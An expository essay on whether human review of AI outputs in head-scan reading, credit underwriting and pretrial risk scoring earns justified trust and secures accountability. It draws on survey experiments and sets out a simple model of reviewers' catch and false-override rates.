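# Human oversight of AI in healthcare, finance and criminal justice: does it earn trust and secure accountability?

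## What human oversight, trust and accountability mean

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is the deliberate monitoring of an AI system by people who can intervene to reduce harm. Hospitals, lenders, police forces and courts use software to estimate whether a person is ill, will repay a loan or will turn up for trial. Usually a professional looks at the estimate before anyone acts on it. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act provides for people to oversee high-risk systems. Patients, customers and lawmakers expect oversight to let them trust the result and to ensure that someone answers for it when it is wrong. Both depend on what the professional does with the estimate, which outsiders rarely see.

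### Three cases

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses the worked example of a radiologist checking a head CT scan for fresh bleeding. The AI tool highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of haemorrhage. The radiologist interprets the images herself, and she can dismiss a mark, add a finding the tool missed or rewrite the report. The patient bears the result, which may be a missed bleed, a late diagnosis or unnecessary treatment.

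An underwriter decides on loan applications for a lender. Each application comes with a credit score, a numerical estimate of how likely the applicant is to default. Within the lender's rules, she may approve someone with a weak score, refuse someone with a good one, ask for more documents, or change the amount or the interest rate. The applicant may be refused or charged more, and the lender loses money if a borrower stops paying, so both have an interest in how she uses her discretion.

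At a pretrial hearing, a judge can release the defendant, attach conditions to the release or order detention. The file includes a risk score that estimates how likely the defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again if released, but the judge can choose any of these options whatever the score. A defendant detained by mistake loses his liberty and perhaps his job, and one released by mistake may injure a stranger.

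Some credit and pretrial scores come from a formula with a handful of weighted factors, which few computer scientists would now call AI. Whether a score counts as AI matters less for oversight. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which enforces data protection rules in EU institutions, covers both simple rule-based systems and machine learning in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025).

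How much each reviewer learns afterwards matters more. A later scan, or the patient's condition, will usually show whether there was a bleed. A lender finds out about defaults only among the people it lent to, because nobody can observe whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Similarly, a court finds out about missed hearings only among the people it released.

### Oversight

The common terms for human oversight describe the person's role. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) name three types. With a human in the loop, a person must review or approve each AI output before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can step in. A human in command determines what the system does at a high level, as a hospital board does when it decides which scans a tool may process. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*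 (2025) defines a human in the loop more loosely, requiring only that humans take an active part in the system's operating cycle. It also adds a fourth type, human out of the loop, for systems that run without any human input.

All three reviewers are in the loop, at least on paper, but a small change in workflow can alter that. If the lender starts to approve every application above a certain score automatically, and the underwriter only looks through a list of approvals at the end of the day, she is on the loop. The label also doesn't depend on how closely a reviewer examines each case, so a judge who copies the recommendation from the score sheet in ten seconds is as much in the loop as one who spends ten minutes questioning it.

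Gaube and colleagues, a group of 20 researchers from computer science, psychology, philosophy, law and neighbouring fields, therefore define oversight by what people do. They consider it a deliberate activity, for which an organisation has to assign someone the role, train them and make room for the work, so a colleague who happens to notice a mistake doesn't count as an overseer. Oversight is meant to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system by comparing its behaviour and outputs with a benchmark, such as a performance threshold, a legal standard or a professional norm. They intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law calls for it, which requires understanding what is going wrong and having enough control to change it. Oversight is successful if it makes harm less likely and less severe.

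Gaube and colleagues distinguish three levels of success, each more demanding than the last. In a *handover*, the radiologist takes over when the tool fails or is given a scan outside its competence. In *error detection*, she recognises that an output is wrong and decides whether to override it. An override is a reviewer's decision to depart from the AI's output. In *synergy*, she corrects the wrong outputs and keeps the right ones, ideally so well that she and the tool together outperform either one alone.

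Two rates describe most of a human reviewer's performance. The catch rate is the share of wrong AI outputs that the reviewer corrects, and the false-override rate is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer changes to wrong ones. Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output despite evidence that it is wrong, lowers the catch rate.

Monitoring can fail before the reviewer makes a judgment, because she must first have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. A judge who sees only the words "high risk" on a form, with no sign of which facts produced them, lacks the information she needs. To intervene, the reviewer must also have the authority, skill and willingness to act, and the action must be feasible without taking too much time or effort.

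Gaube and colleagues argue for at least three layers of oversight. Real-time oversight corrects or stops single outputs before they do harm. Systemic oversight looks across many cases and changes the model, the task or the organisation. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. They say compliance oversight also works in real time, but their example, a compliance officer who uses patient reports to order retraining, must take much longer. They tried their template on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. They did not try it on lending or courts, but the layers fit both fairly easily.

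| Layer | Head scan | Credit score | Pretrial risk score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Radiologist corrects the report on one patient | Underwriter overrides one score | Judge departs from one score |
| Systemic | Safety officer and developer look for drift, a decline in the model's performance over time | Independent staff compare predicted with actual defaults | Analysts compare scores with missed court dates across many defendants |
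| Compliance | Compliance officer uses patient reports to order retraining | Compliance officer checks refusals against lending law | Court administrators check that the tool stays within its legal purpose |

Banks call much of the systemic layer "model validation", which is the testing of a model, before and during use, by people independent of those who built it.

The layers catch different faults. Suppose the haemorrhage tool misses more bleeds in older patients. A radiologist who sees one patient at a time may never notice, but a safety officer with a year of results could see it quickly. The EDPS nonetheless regards real-time oversight as potentially the most consequential kind, because it is the last chance to stop an output before it affects a person. A hospital needs both kinds of oversight, but the patient meets only the radiologist, and her presence is what reassures him.

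### Trust

Trust is an attitude, and trustworthiness is a property of whoever is trusted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* distinguishes the two because one often exists without the other. For example, a patient can trust a careless radiologist and distrust an excellent one. Trusting someone means accepting some vulnerability to them and relying on them to be competent and willing to do a particular thing. Most philosophers think trust also requires something more than reliance. We rely on an alarm clock, but when it breaks we feel disappointed, not betrayed.

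Goodwill may be what distinguishes trust from reliance. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) takes up the philosopher Karen Jones's account of trust as optimism about another person's goodwill. It concludes that an AI system is the wrong sort of thing to trust in this sense, because it has no goodwill towards the patient and no motive to act in his interest. If so, the patient relies on the tool but trusts the doctor, which would help explain why a doctor's presence can comfort people who know nothing about how she uses the software. However, the theory is contested. We seem to trust strangers without presuming that they wish us well, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Jones herself later gave up the goodwill account.

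For oversight, it matters more whether trust is deserved. The encyclopedia distinguishes *justified* trust, for which a person has good evidence, from *well-grounded* trust, whose object really is trustworthy. Victims of a skilful fraud have justified trust that is not well-grounded. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) proposes a causal test for AI. Trust is *warranted* if it results from the system's trustworthiness, so that a change in the trustworthiness would change the trust. For example, a hospital might quietly replace its haemorrhage tool with a worse one. If the radiologists' confidence would fall as the errors mounted, their trust in the old tool was warranted. If their confidence would not change, it was based on something else, perhaps the vendor's name or a polished screen. Trust in a good system can also be unwarranted, in which case its users avoid harm only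 by luck.

The test works just as well on the human half of the arrangement. Imagine now that the radiologist stops looking at the scans and simply signs the reports. Would her patients trust the reports any less? Most of them would have no way of finding out. They would still believe that a doctor had checked the result, and the belief would be true only in the sense that a doctor's name stood at the bottom. This is nominal review: a person signs off without the time, information or authority to change the result. (Lawyers have tests for telling it from real review.)

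Justified trust in a supervised AI system therefore has to mean trust that rests on true beliefs about how well the AI and its human oversight work, which is stricter than the encyclopedia's use of the phrase. The same standard applies to distrust, which is misplaced when a patient refuses a sound tool that an attentive doctor supervises.

### Accountability

The political scientist Mark Bovens complained that accountability had become a "dustbin filled with good intentions", a word for anything admirable in government. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens (2007) defined it narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor must explain and justify his or her conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) notes that researchers on algorithms have widely adopted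 this definition.

Each part excludes something that people often mistake for accountability. A lender that publishes statistics on its credit model is transparent, but it is not accountable unless a specific forum examines the figures and can question the lender about them. A bank that consults customers before it buys a model is responsive, but this is not accountability, which concerns past conduct. An actor who can ignore the forum's verdict without consequences has only supplied information. Consequences need only be possible, and they can be informal, such as damage to a reputation. They can also come from a body other than the forum. Many ombudsmen cannot punish anyone, yet they obtain redress because their findings put pressure on those who can.

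The radiologist's forum might be a hospital review panel, a professional regulator or a court. *Accountability Framework for Healthcare AI Systems* (2025) finds such forums at several levels of a health system and separates them from the principal, the party that delegated the task. The underwriter answers to her managers and the lender to its regulator. The judge has to give reasons that a higher court can review. People affected by a decision can also try to act as a forum by demanding an explanation or a remedy. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* calls this accountability-seeking and stresses that its outcome is uncertain, because the institution may comply, negotiate, deflect or refuse.

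AI itself fits poorly into the role of actor. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applies the same scheme to AI and finds that in too many cases today we cannot question a system or discuss its actions with it, let alone sanction it. Kun wants AI to be accountable to those it affects. While it is not, an identifiable person or body has to explain what the system did and face the consequences. The human reviewer is the obvious candidate, but may be the wrong one if she had little power over the result. In their hiring example, Gaube and colleagues found a risk that responsibility would be diffused between two people who both officially held the oversight role.

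A decision can be accurate without anyone being accountable for it. Suppose the haemorrhage tool finds nothing, a report goes out under a radiologist's name, and the patient is well. The report is correct, but the hospital has no record of whether anyone opened the images, nobody has a duty to explain the report, and the patient has no panel or regulator to take questions to.

Now suppose the tool marks a bleed, the radiologist dismisses the mark as a flaw in the image, and the patient turns out to be bleeding. The log shows the mark and her override. A review panel asks her to account for the override, finds her reasons poor and puts her under supervision. This time the decision was wrong, but the accountability was complete. It came too late to help this patient, although Bovens points out that accountability also serves prevention. The next radiologist who dismisses a mark will know that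 someone may ask why.

The judge's case is harder to divide up in this way. A court can test part of what the risk score predicts by checking whether the people it released came back for trial, but that doesn't show whether detention was the right decision. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that legal proceedings have no ground truth outside the procedure, so the outcome of one can only be assessed through another. A radiologist's accuracy can partly make up for weak accountability, because later evidence eventually shows who was right. Judges have much less evidence of this kind, so more depends on their duty to give reasons and face an appeal.

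### What a reviewer is for

People who accept these definitions still disagree about why there should be a human reviewer. Some hold that institutions owe people a human decision, however accurate the AI is. Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, argues that when life or liberty is at stake, respect for human dignity requires a moral agent who owns the decision, even if an AI would consistently reach the same conclusions as the experts. Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson, as summarised by the legal review site Jotwell, hold that those who judge should themselves be vulnerable to judgment. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that AI judges might serve the same democratic ends by other means. Accuracy figures cannot settle that dispute, but they are directly relevant to whether human review works and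 whether it leads to better decisions. The EDPS holds that review can work if operators have the means to override the system, the relevant information, real authority and intentions that fit the role. Sceptics such as Ben Green answer that review by individuals mostly gives false reassurance, and that institutions should have to show that a system is fit for use. Others would put performance ahead of any human presence. The legal scholar Aziz Huq, whose article is discussed in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024), examines the possible grounds for a right to a human decision, finds each inadequate, and suggests that people should insist on better decisions, whether a human or a machine makes them.

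## Why people ask for a human and for transparency

In *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) asked 3,000 US adults to imagine visiting a clinic with a rash that might be dry skin, psoriasis or scabies. A booth at the clinic photographs the rash, and an AI model gives an initial diagnosis. Each person saw six pairs of these visits, chose one from each pair, and rated from 1 to 5 how much they would trust each diagnosis, for a total of 36,000 rated visits.

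The visits varied in six ways: how well the AI performed, what data its developers had trained it on, whether a clinician was present, and whether the AI had US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approval, Mayo Clinic certification, or local hospital certification. This design, called a conjoint experiment, infers what people value from their choices between bundles of features. It avoids asking directly whether a clinician matters, because almost anyone would say yes.

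The researchers set each feature at random. Visits with a clinician therefore had, on average, the same mix of good and bad AI, approvals and training data as visits without one, and any difference in how often people chose them must come from the clinician. Statisticians call this difference the average marginal component effect:

effect of a clinician = share of visits chosen when a clinician is present − share chosen when no clinician is present,

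averaged over the combinations of the other five features. Bracic and colleagues estimated the effects with a linear regression, and they adjusted the margins of error because 12 ratings from one person are not 12 independent opinions. A clinician's presence raised the chance of choosing a visit by 18.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 17.3 to 19.5. Respondents had to pick one visit from every pair, so this means they chose about 59% of the visits with a clinician and 41% of those without.

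| Feature of the visit | Compared with | Change in the chance of choosing it (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | +32.5 |
| AI about as good as a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | +24.8 |
| AI about as good as a general practitioner | AI worse than a general practitioner | +19.1 |
| Clinician present | No clinician | +18.4 |
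| AI trained on representative US data | No information about the data | +11.9 |
| FDA approval | No approval | +11.1 |
| Mayo Clinic certification | No certification | +11.1 |
| Local hospital certification | No certification | +7.8 |

Bracic and colleagues conclude that the AI's performance mattered most. This holds when the comparison starts from an AI worse than a general practitioner, which hospitals would be unlikely to promote. Going from an AI as good as a general practitioner to one better than a specialist adds only 13.4 points, less than adding a clinician does. People seem to insist on a competent tool first and, once they have one, to prefer adding a person over more accuracy.

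The results on training data are harder to interpret. Respondents preferred representative data, but they treated an AI trained on disproportionately white, male and wealthy people no differently from one they knew nothing about. Perhaps they assume the worst when told nothing, in which case a hospital gains nothing by keeping quiet about a biased dataset. Or perhaps many of them did not see why the skew would matter for a rash.

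### What a hypothetical rash cannot show

The description of each visit listed a clinician's presence only as "yes" or "no", without specifying whether she would examine the rash, look at the AI's diagnosis or have any power to change it. Bracic and colleagues use her presence as a proxy for a human in the loop, but respondents had to imagine what her role would be. The 18.4 points therefore measure the appeal of having a clinician in the room, which may be quite different from the appeal of effective oversight.

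The published effects average over all levels of AI performance, so they don't show whether people wanted the clinician more when the AI was poor. Knowing this would help explain why they wanted her. Her effect should shrink as the AI improves if they valued her as a check on errors, but stay much the same if they valued her company or sympathy.

The scenario also left out most of what makes the choice difficult in practice. All the visits cost the same, and no one had to wait longer to see a clinician. Bracic and colleagues worry about this trade-off between access and seeing a clinician, because a strong preference for clinicians limits how far AI can extend care to places with few of them. The scenario concerned a rash, which carries only moderate risk, and the respondents came from an online panel. They were also given all six facts, whereas real patients rarely learn how their hospital's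 AI performs or who has certified it.

A doctor's involvement does not always reassure people. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, showed people four short online exchanges in which a patient's medical question is answered. One group believed that a doctor had written the answers, another that an AI had, and a third that a doctor and an AI had worked together. Everyone read the same text, which ChatGPT had written and a doctor had checked. Across two experiments with 2,280 participants, people rated the advice as more reliable and more empathetic when they thought it came from a doctor alone. They rated it no higher when they thought a doctor had worked with AI than when they thought it came from AI alone.

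The differences were small, a little under 0.3 standard deviations in the first experiment. In the second, participants were also less willing to follow advice that involved AI, but were just as likely to save a link to the platform that had supposedly produced it.

The two studies are compatible if people judge by comparison. Bracic's respondents saw two visits involving AI side by side, and the clinician was an obvious advantage of one. Each of Reis's participants saw a single label, and "doctor with AI" may have sounded like a doctor who had handed over part of the job. Reis and colleagues mention another study in which people trusted the combination more after being assured that humans would unequivocally make the decision. If that result holds generally, people care about who appears to be in charge.

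People trust doctors less when told that they use AI. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the same three researchers had 1,276 adults rate a doctor. The average trustworthiness rating was 3.88 points when AI was not mentioned, 3.62 when the doctor was said to use it for diagnosis, and 3.66 when the doctor was said to use it only for administration. A hospital that is open about its AI may therefore lose some of the trust that patients place in its doctors.

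*Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (2026) found that people were more likely to believe advice from a human nurse than from AI, but that whether the advice matched their intuitions mattered more. Patients may therefore believe a chatbot that confirms what they already thought over a nurse who recommends something surprising.

### Borrowers and defendants

Researchers have studied patients far more than borrowers or defendants, and recent surveys of people who have faced a credit refusal or a risk score are hard to find. The most useful evidence comes from *Worse Than Human?* (2022), in which the legal scholars Derek Bambauer and Michael Risch surveyed about 4,000 members of the public. Their scenarios included a bank loan and a civil fine. They assigned each respondent a human or an algorithm as decision-maker, then offered the chance to switch.

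Brookings' *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers*, which presents the same survey, reports that respondents chose the algorithm 52.2% of the time. Their choices depended on accuracy, speed and cost, which the researchers varied, and on which decision-maker they had started with, so the figure does not show a general preference for algorithms. More people wanted a human as the stakes rose. Someone might let software settle a small fine but want a person to decide on a mortgage, and detention before trial is far more serious than either.

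Lenders have a commercial reason to care whether a human or an algorithm makes a decision. *Thumbs Up or Down*, a set of eleven studies of decisions such as whether to accept a consumer's application, found that people were less pleased with an acceptance when it came from an algorithm, because it is easier to take credit for a favourable decision made by a human. The gap was smaller for rejections. A lender that wanted to please its customers would therefore assign its staff to approvals, although rejected applicants are the ones who need somebody to check the decision.

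Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman found that people considered a legal decision less legitimate the more AI was involved. Crootof, Kaminski and Price cite this in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) as a sign that a human could make a decision appear more legitimate, whether or not she gives accurate reasons for it. They also note that it mattered far more in the study whether someone had gathered the data for that decision or a third party had aggregated it. If defendants think the same way, a judge's presence won't satisfy a defendant who objects to the facts that went into an AI's score. He would need to be able to see and correct those facts.

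### What professionals want

The clinicians who review AI outputs have different concerns. Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, surveyed 57 emergency and intensive care clinicians at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta and interviewed 11. Three quarters of those surveyed would trust AI for a stable patient on a ward, but 44% would trust it for a critically ill one in intensive care. Every respondent rated transparency as important or very important, and 79% agreed that understanding how AI produces its outputs increases their trust.

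Above all, the interviewees wanted control. Ten of the 11 preferred alerts they could opt into, and a nurse practitioner said that "you should be able to override the tool's recommendation". Eight preferred an alert that did not mention AI, partly because they were tired of the term. The sample was small, the alerts were mock-ups that differed in several ways at once, and several of the researchers work on a trial of the tool behind the alerts. Still, one would expect these preferences from people who have to act on the output and live with the result.

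*Stakeholder Perspectives on Trustworthy AI for Parkinson Disease Management* (Alves, Alhussein and colleagues, 2025) reports on workshops with 11 people with Parkinson's disease and six health professionals, where responsibility came up. One patient thought it "always good to know that someone is supervising the decision". One professional compared AI to a CT machine, which nobody would blame for a mistake, and said the doctor has final responsibility. Another thought AI should be accountable only if an employer had imposed it.

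The patient and the doctor can both ask for a human in the loop and mean different things. The patient wants someone to look after him. The doctor wants the authority to disagree with the software, and some protection if her employer makes her use it. An arrangement could easily serve one and not the other. For example, a hospital might give its radiologists the control they asked for by letting them override the haemorrhage tool whenever they like, but never tell patients that there is a tool. Those patients would be trusting an arrangement that nobody had described to them.

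### What lawmakers might want

Laws that require a human reviewer seldom specify what she is for. Crootof and colleagues, three American law professors, list nine roles that a lawmaker may have in mind:

- correcting the system's outputs;
- acting as a backstop when the system fails;
- giving reasons for the decision;
- protecting the dignity of those affected;
- bearing liability or blame;
- standing in as proof that something has been done, or for other people and their values;
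- slowing decisions down;
- keeping a human in a job;
- connecting the system to its users.

One person often fills several of these roles, and only some of them concern accuracy. A lawmaker who wants to slow down automated detention decisions might accept a few more mistakes in exchange. If the law requires a reviewer in order to preserve jobs, hiring her is enough to fulfil that purpose, so it would be odd for a defendant to find her presence reassuring.

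The list describes what lawmakers want, so it has no separate role for someone who can be persuaded to change their mind. The chance to persuade someone is one of the things that people affected by decisions want most.

### Trust without improvement

The psychologist Markus Langer, the philosopher Kevin Baum and the legal scholar Johann Laux argue in In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* that human oversight may increase trust without improving anything. They imagine two hospitals that draw up treatment plans with an AI called DocBot. One uses the plans as they are, and the other has doctors review them. Most people would presumably prefer the second hospital. But if its doctors rarely spot DocBot's mistakes, cannot explain its plans and have no authority to change them, patients would trust the second hospital more while getting the same treatment as at the first.

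The argument has two empirical premises. One is that adding a human makes people more willing to accept AI, for which Langer, Baum and Laux find strong evidence. The other is that humans often fail to reduce the risks of AI, for which the evidence belongs to later sections. If both are true, oversight can spread systems that deserve less trust than they get. Ben Green makes a similar point about governments in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), using the term "skeuomorphic humanity" for what amounts to nominal review. (A skeuomorph is a design that imitates an older object, such as the picture of a credit card on a phone.)

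*Putting a Human in the Loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2022) comes close to a direct test of whether people want a human involved. When participants in its online experiment had to delegate a decision completely, 66% already preferred an algorithm to an equally accurate human. Having a human in the loop raised that share by only 7 percentage points and made the decisions less accurate.

Believing that advice comes from a human can also raise professionals' opinion of it. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert* (2025), licensed mental health clinicians read psychological advice without knowing whether an expert or an AI had written it. Their guesses about the source were about as accurate as chance, but they rated advice higher when they believed an expert had written it, even when they were wrong.

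This does not mean that trusting human oversight is generally a mistake. A patient may also want a reviewer for reasons other than catching errors, and each reason depends on a different belief about what the reviewer does.

### When the trust would be justified

The most obvious reason to want a human reviewer is to correct errors. Crootof and colleagues describe a Michigan system that accused people of unemployment fraud and began to garnish their wages and tax refunds without any human involvement. A later audit found that 93% of its accusations were wrong. Where a human had reviewed the case, 44% were wrong, which is much lower but still very high. The two groups of cases may also have differed in other ways. Trust in a reviewer to correct errors is justified only if she corrects more outputs than she spoils, and corrects enough of them to matter to the person relying on her.

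People also expect a human to notice what is unusual about them. Reis and colleagues suggest that "uniqueness neglect", the belief that AI will overlook a person's individual characteristics, may partly explain why their participants rated AI advice lower. In-Mind cites work by Longoni and colleagues showing that people think humans are better at considering individual circumstances. Humans sometimes are better at this, but only when they know something relevant that the software does not. For example, a doctor who knows that her patient is a Jehovah's Witness can adjust an estimate of surgical risk that assumes a blood transfusion is available. An underwriter who sees only the figures that went into the credit score has no individual circumstances to consider. And if reviewers make exceptions for everyone, similar applicants no longer get similar treatment, which was one of the attractions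 of using a score.

People may also prefer human reviewers for a less high-minded reason, which is that humans seem easier to influence towards a favourable outcome. Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023) propose this in *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review*. In their online study, people with a stronger desire for control over their lives had a stronger preference for human review. Their trust in human review is justified if they can reach the reviewer before the decision is final and the reviewer is allowed to change it. A defendant can address the judge at a hearing, but a loan applicant may never find out who the underwriter was.

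However, a reviewer who can be persuaded does not necessarily make better decisions. An applicant can improve the decision by producing a missing payslip, but one who relies on charm may get a loan he can't repay. Persuadable reviewers most help the applicants who are best at persuading them, so a lender's customers as a group have less reason to welcome them than each customer has individually. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), an earlier study by Lyons and others, examined written submissions on algorithmic decisions and found that few considered whether existing forms of human review would suit such decisions.

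A reviewer has to understand what she is explaining. If a pretrial score comes from a simple formula, a judge can learn which factors counted against the defendant. A radiologist may not know why the haemorrhage tool marked a region, but she can show the patient the bleed, which is probably what he wanted to know. If a reviewer could neither explain how the tool reached its result nor show the evidence for it, and made up a plausible reason afterwards, the patient would leave satisfied with an explanation that had nothing to do with the decision.

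On a view like Susienka's, by contrast, dignity does not depend on the quality of the result. Crootof and colleagues distinguish a strong argument, that a human decision is inherently more respectful, from a weaker one, that a human does something to make the process less objectifying, such as listening. The weaker argument holds only if the reviewer actually does this. It might involve hearing a plea, since Jotwell's commentary on judging says litigants should be able to plead with someone who can understand, on a visceral level, the boredom and violence of a prison stay. The strong argument requires less, but a human must still really decide. A judge who signs whatever the score recommends has not done so, and therefore has not shown the defendant that respect. Some reject the strong argument altogether, including the legal scholar Tal Zarsky, who calls this view of automated decisions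 "neo-Luddite".

Finally, people want someone to blame. A name on the report is enough to satisfy that wish, even if it is the wrong name. Crootof and colleagues describe the collision of the destroyer USS John S. McCain in 2017, which killed ten sailors. The ship's navigation system had a confusing display, and neither helmsman realised which station was steering. The US Navy charged the captain with homicide and then spent heavily on a modified version of the same system. Anyone who wanted a human to answer for the accident got one, but the people who had designed and bought the system faced no known consequences. Trust in accountability is justified when the person who answers had the power, information and time to prevent the harm, or when whoever withheld them has to answer instead. (Liability law has its own rules about this.)

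A reviewer can pass some of these tests and fail others. A radiologist who adds nothing to the tool's accuracy may still explain a scan well, and an underwriter who is excellent at catching errors may be impossible to reach. Patients or borrowers therefore learn very little from being told that "a human reviews every decision". They would need to know what the reviewer sees, how long she has, what she is allowed to change and how often her changes are right.

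Demands for transparency usually focus, wrongly, on the AI rather than on the person overseeing it. The clinicians at Emory wanted to understand the AI. Bracic's respondents learned about the AI's training data, performance and certificates, but all they learned about the clinician was that she was present.

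## How a reviewer can improve or worsen an AI's decisions

A radiologist who checks an AI tool's reading of a head scan can correct a wrong result, but she can also overrule a correct one. Her patients are better off only if the corrections outweigh the new mistakes. Whether they do depends on both her judgment and the tool's accuracy.

### The steps of a review

A reviewer may form her own view of the case before or after she sees the AI's output, and compare the two. She may instead only check whether the output looks plausible. Either way, she then accepts the output or overrides it.

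*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes what can happen when a person decides first and the AI then disagrees. If she was right, she can keep her answer or wrongly give it up, which the paper calls over-reliance. If she was wrong, she can adopt the AI's answer or keep her own. When the AI agrees with her, her final answer doesn't show how much she relied on it. A hospital therefore can't tell from reports that agree with the AI whether its radiologists read the scans or just signed the reports.

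Agreement between a reviewer and an AI tool also hides mistakes they share. If a radiologist and the tool both miss a small bleed, comparing their readings gives her no reason to look again.

### When review helps

For a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a scan shows a bleed, three numbers determine the effect of review. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *c* the reviewer's catch rate (the share of wrong outputs she corrects) and *s* her false-override rate (the share of correct outputs she spoils). The final decision is right if the AI was right and she left it alone, which happens in a(1 − s) of all cases. It is also right if the AI was wrong and she corrected it, which happens in (1 − a)c of them. Adding the two gives

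joint accuracy = a(1 − s) + (1 − a)c.

Review improves on the AI only if this is greater than *a*, which simplifies to

c/s > a/(1 − a).

The right-hand side is the number of correct outputs for each wrong one. For a tool that is right 90% of the time, that number is nine, so the reviewer must be more than nine times as likely to override a wrong output as a correct one.

| AI accuracy | Catch rate | False-override rate | Errors corrected per 1,000 cases | Errors added per 1,000 cases | Joint accuracy |
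|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40% | 5% | 40 | 45 | 89.5% |
| 90% | 40% | 2% | 40 | 18 | 92.2% |
| 99% | 40% | 2% | 4 | 20 | 97.4% |

The reviewer in the first row catches 40 of the tool's 100 errors but spoils 45 of its 900 correct results, leaving the hospital slightly worse off. The reviewer in the second row catches no more errors but spoils fewer correct results, so she improves on the tool. In the third row, the same reviewer does harm because she works with a tool that is right 99% of the time. To improve on that tool, she would have to catch errors at more than 99 times the rate at which she spoils correct results, and her ratio is 20. Even a reviewer who caught all of that tool's errors would do harm if she spoiled more than about 1% of its correct results.

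The figures are illustrative, and the model is simplified. It treats the two rates as fixed, although reviewers behave differently when they know a tool is good. Estimating the rates also requires knowing which outputs were wrong, which is harder for a lender or a court than for a hospital.

In-Mind raises the question of how often doctors who are right in 80% of cases could tell the correct outputs from the wrong ones of an AI that is right in 90%. If such a doctor ignores the AI and her mistakes are independent of its mistakes, she will correct 80% of its wrong outputs and spoil 20% of its correct ones, and joint accuracy will fall to her own 80%. She would improve on the AI only if the share of wrong outputs she corrected were more than nine times the share of correct outputs she spoiled, and here it is four times. To reach that ratio, she would have to accept the AI's answer most of the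 time and override it only where she had a particular reason to think it wrong.

A manager learns little from the override rate alone. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right in two thirds of cases and people who follow it two thirds of the time. The final decisions are 100% accurate if these people override only wrong outputs, but 33.3% accurate if they override only correct ones.

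*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates two sources of loss: relying on the AI too much or too little overall, and failing to recognise which of its outputs are wrong. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical changes only how much they rely on the AI. They will override more wrong outputs but also more correct ones, so their decisions may get better or worse overall.

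The formula also counts every error equally. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 scans show a bleed. The tool misses 20 of them and raises 80 false alarms on the other 900 scans, so it is right 90% of the time. The reviewer from the first row of the table finds 8 of the missed bleeds and dismisses 32 of the false alarms, but she also dismisses 4 real bleeds and adds 41 false alarms. Missed bleeds fall from 20 to 16 and false alarms rise from 80 to 89. That is five more errors in total, yet the review is worth having if a missed bleed is more than 2.25 times as bad as a false alarm, and most doctors would presumably put the figure much higher. A judge makes a similar trade between wrongful detention and wrongful release, but people disagree far more about how to weigh those two errors.

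### Why reviewers miss errors

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes two forms of automation bias. A person makes an omission error when she overlooks a problem because the system did not flag it, and a commission error when she acts on a false flag despite information that contradicts it. Complex tasks and time pressure make people more likely to over-rely on the system.

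Faulty computer advice misled people long before current AI. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* describes how such advice led experienced pilots into dangerous decisions in flight simulators, and how radiologists in an early study of computer-aided mammography missed cancers when the computer's output was wrong. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011), a review focused on healthcare, found that most studies of decision support reported better performance overall, but that researchers often failed to recognise the new errors it could introduce.

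Attention also fades when errors are rare. A radiologist who checks 50 outputs a day from a tool that is right 99% of the time will see an average of one error every two days. Because almost every output she checks is right, checking comes to feel like a waste of time. If her catch rate falls as a result, she becomes less useful as the tool improves, because there are fewer errors to find and she finds a smaller share of them.

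Reviewers can also be influenced by seeing the AI's output too early. People who see a number or an answer before forming their own view tend to start from it and adjust too little, which psychologists call anchoring. A radiologist who has just read "haemorrhage probability 85%" may interpret a faint shadow differently from one who has not seen the estimate. She may also believe that she reached her conclusion independently, which makes anchoring hard to correct by asking her to be careful.

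### Why reviewers spoil correct answers

People also ignore good advice, perhaps more often than they follow bad advice. In the question-answering task of *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), participants missed 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from the AI and were misled on 1.7%. The paper cites a systematic review by Hemmer and colleagues that found under-reliance more common than over-reliance across human-AI systems, although the balance depended a good deal on context.

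As an AI gets better, people do not seem to increase their reliance on it enough. *Leaving money on the table* (2025) reports an experiment in which 127 people tried to detect a signal, with and without a diagnostic aid. The researchers varied how reliable the aid was and how hard the task was. People always did worse than an optimal strategy would have, and the gap was largest when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest.

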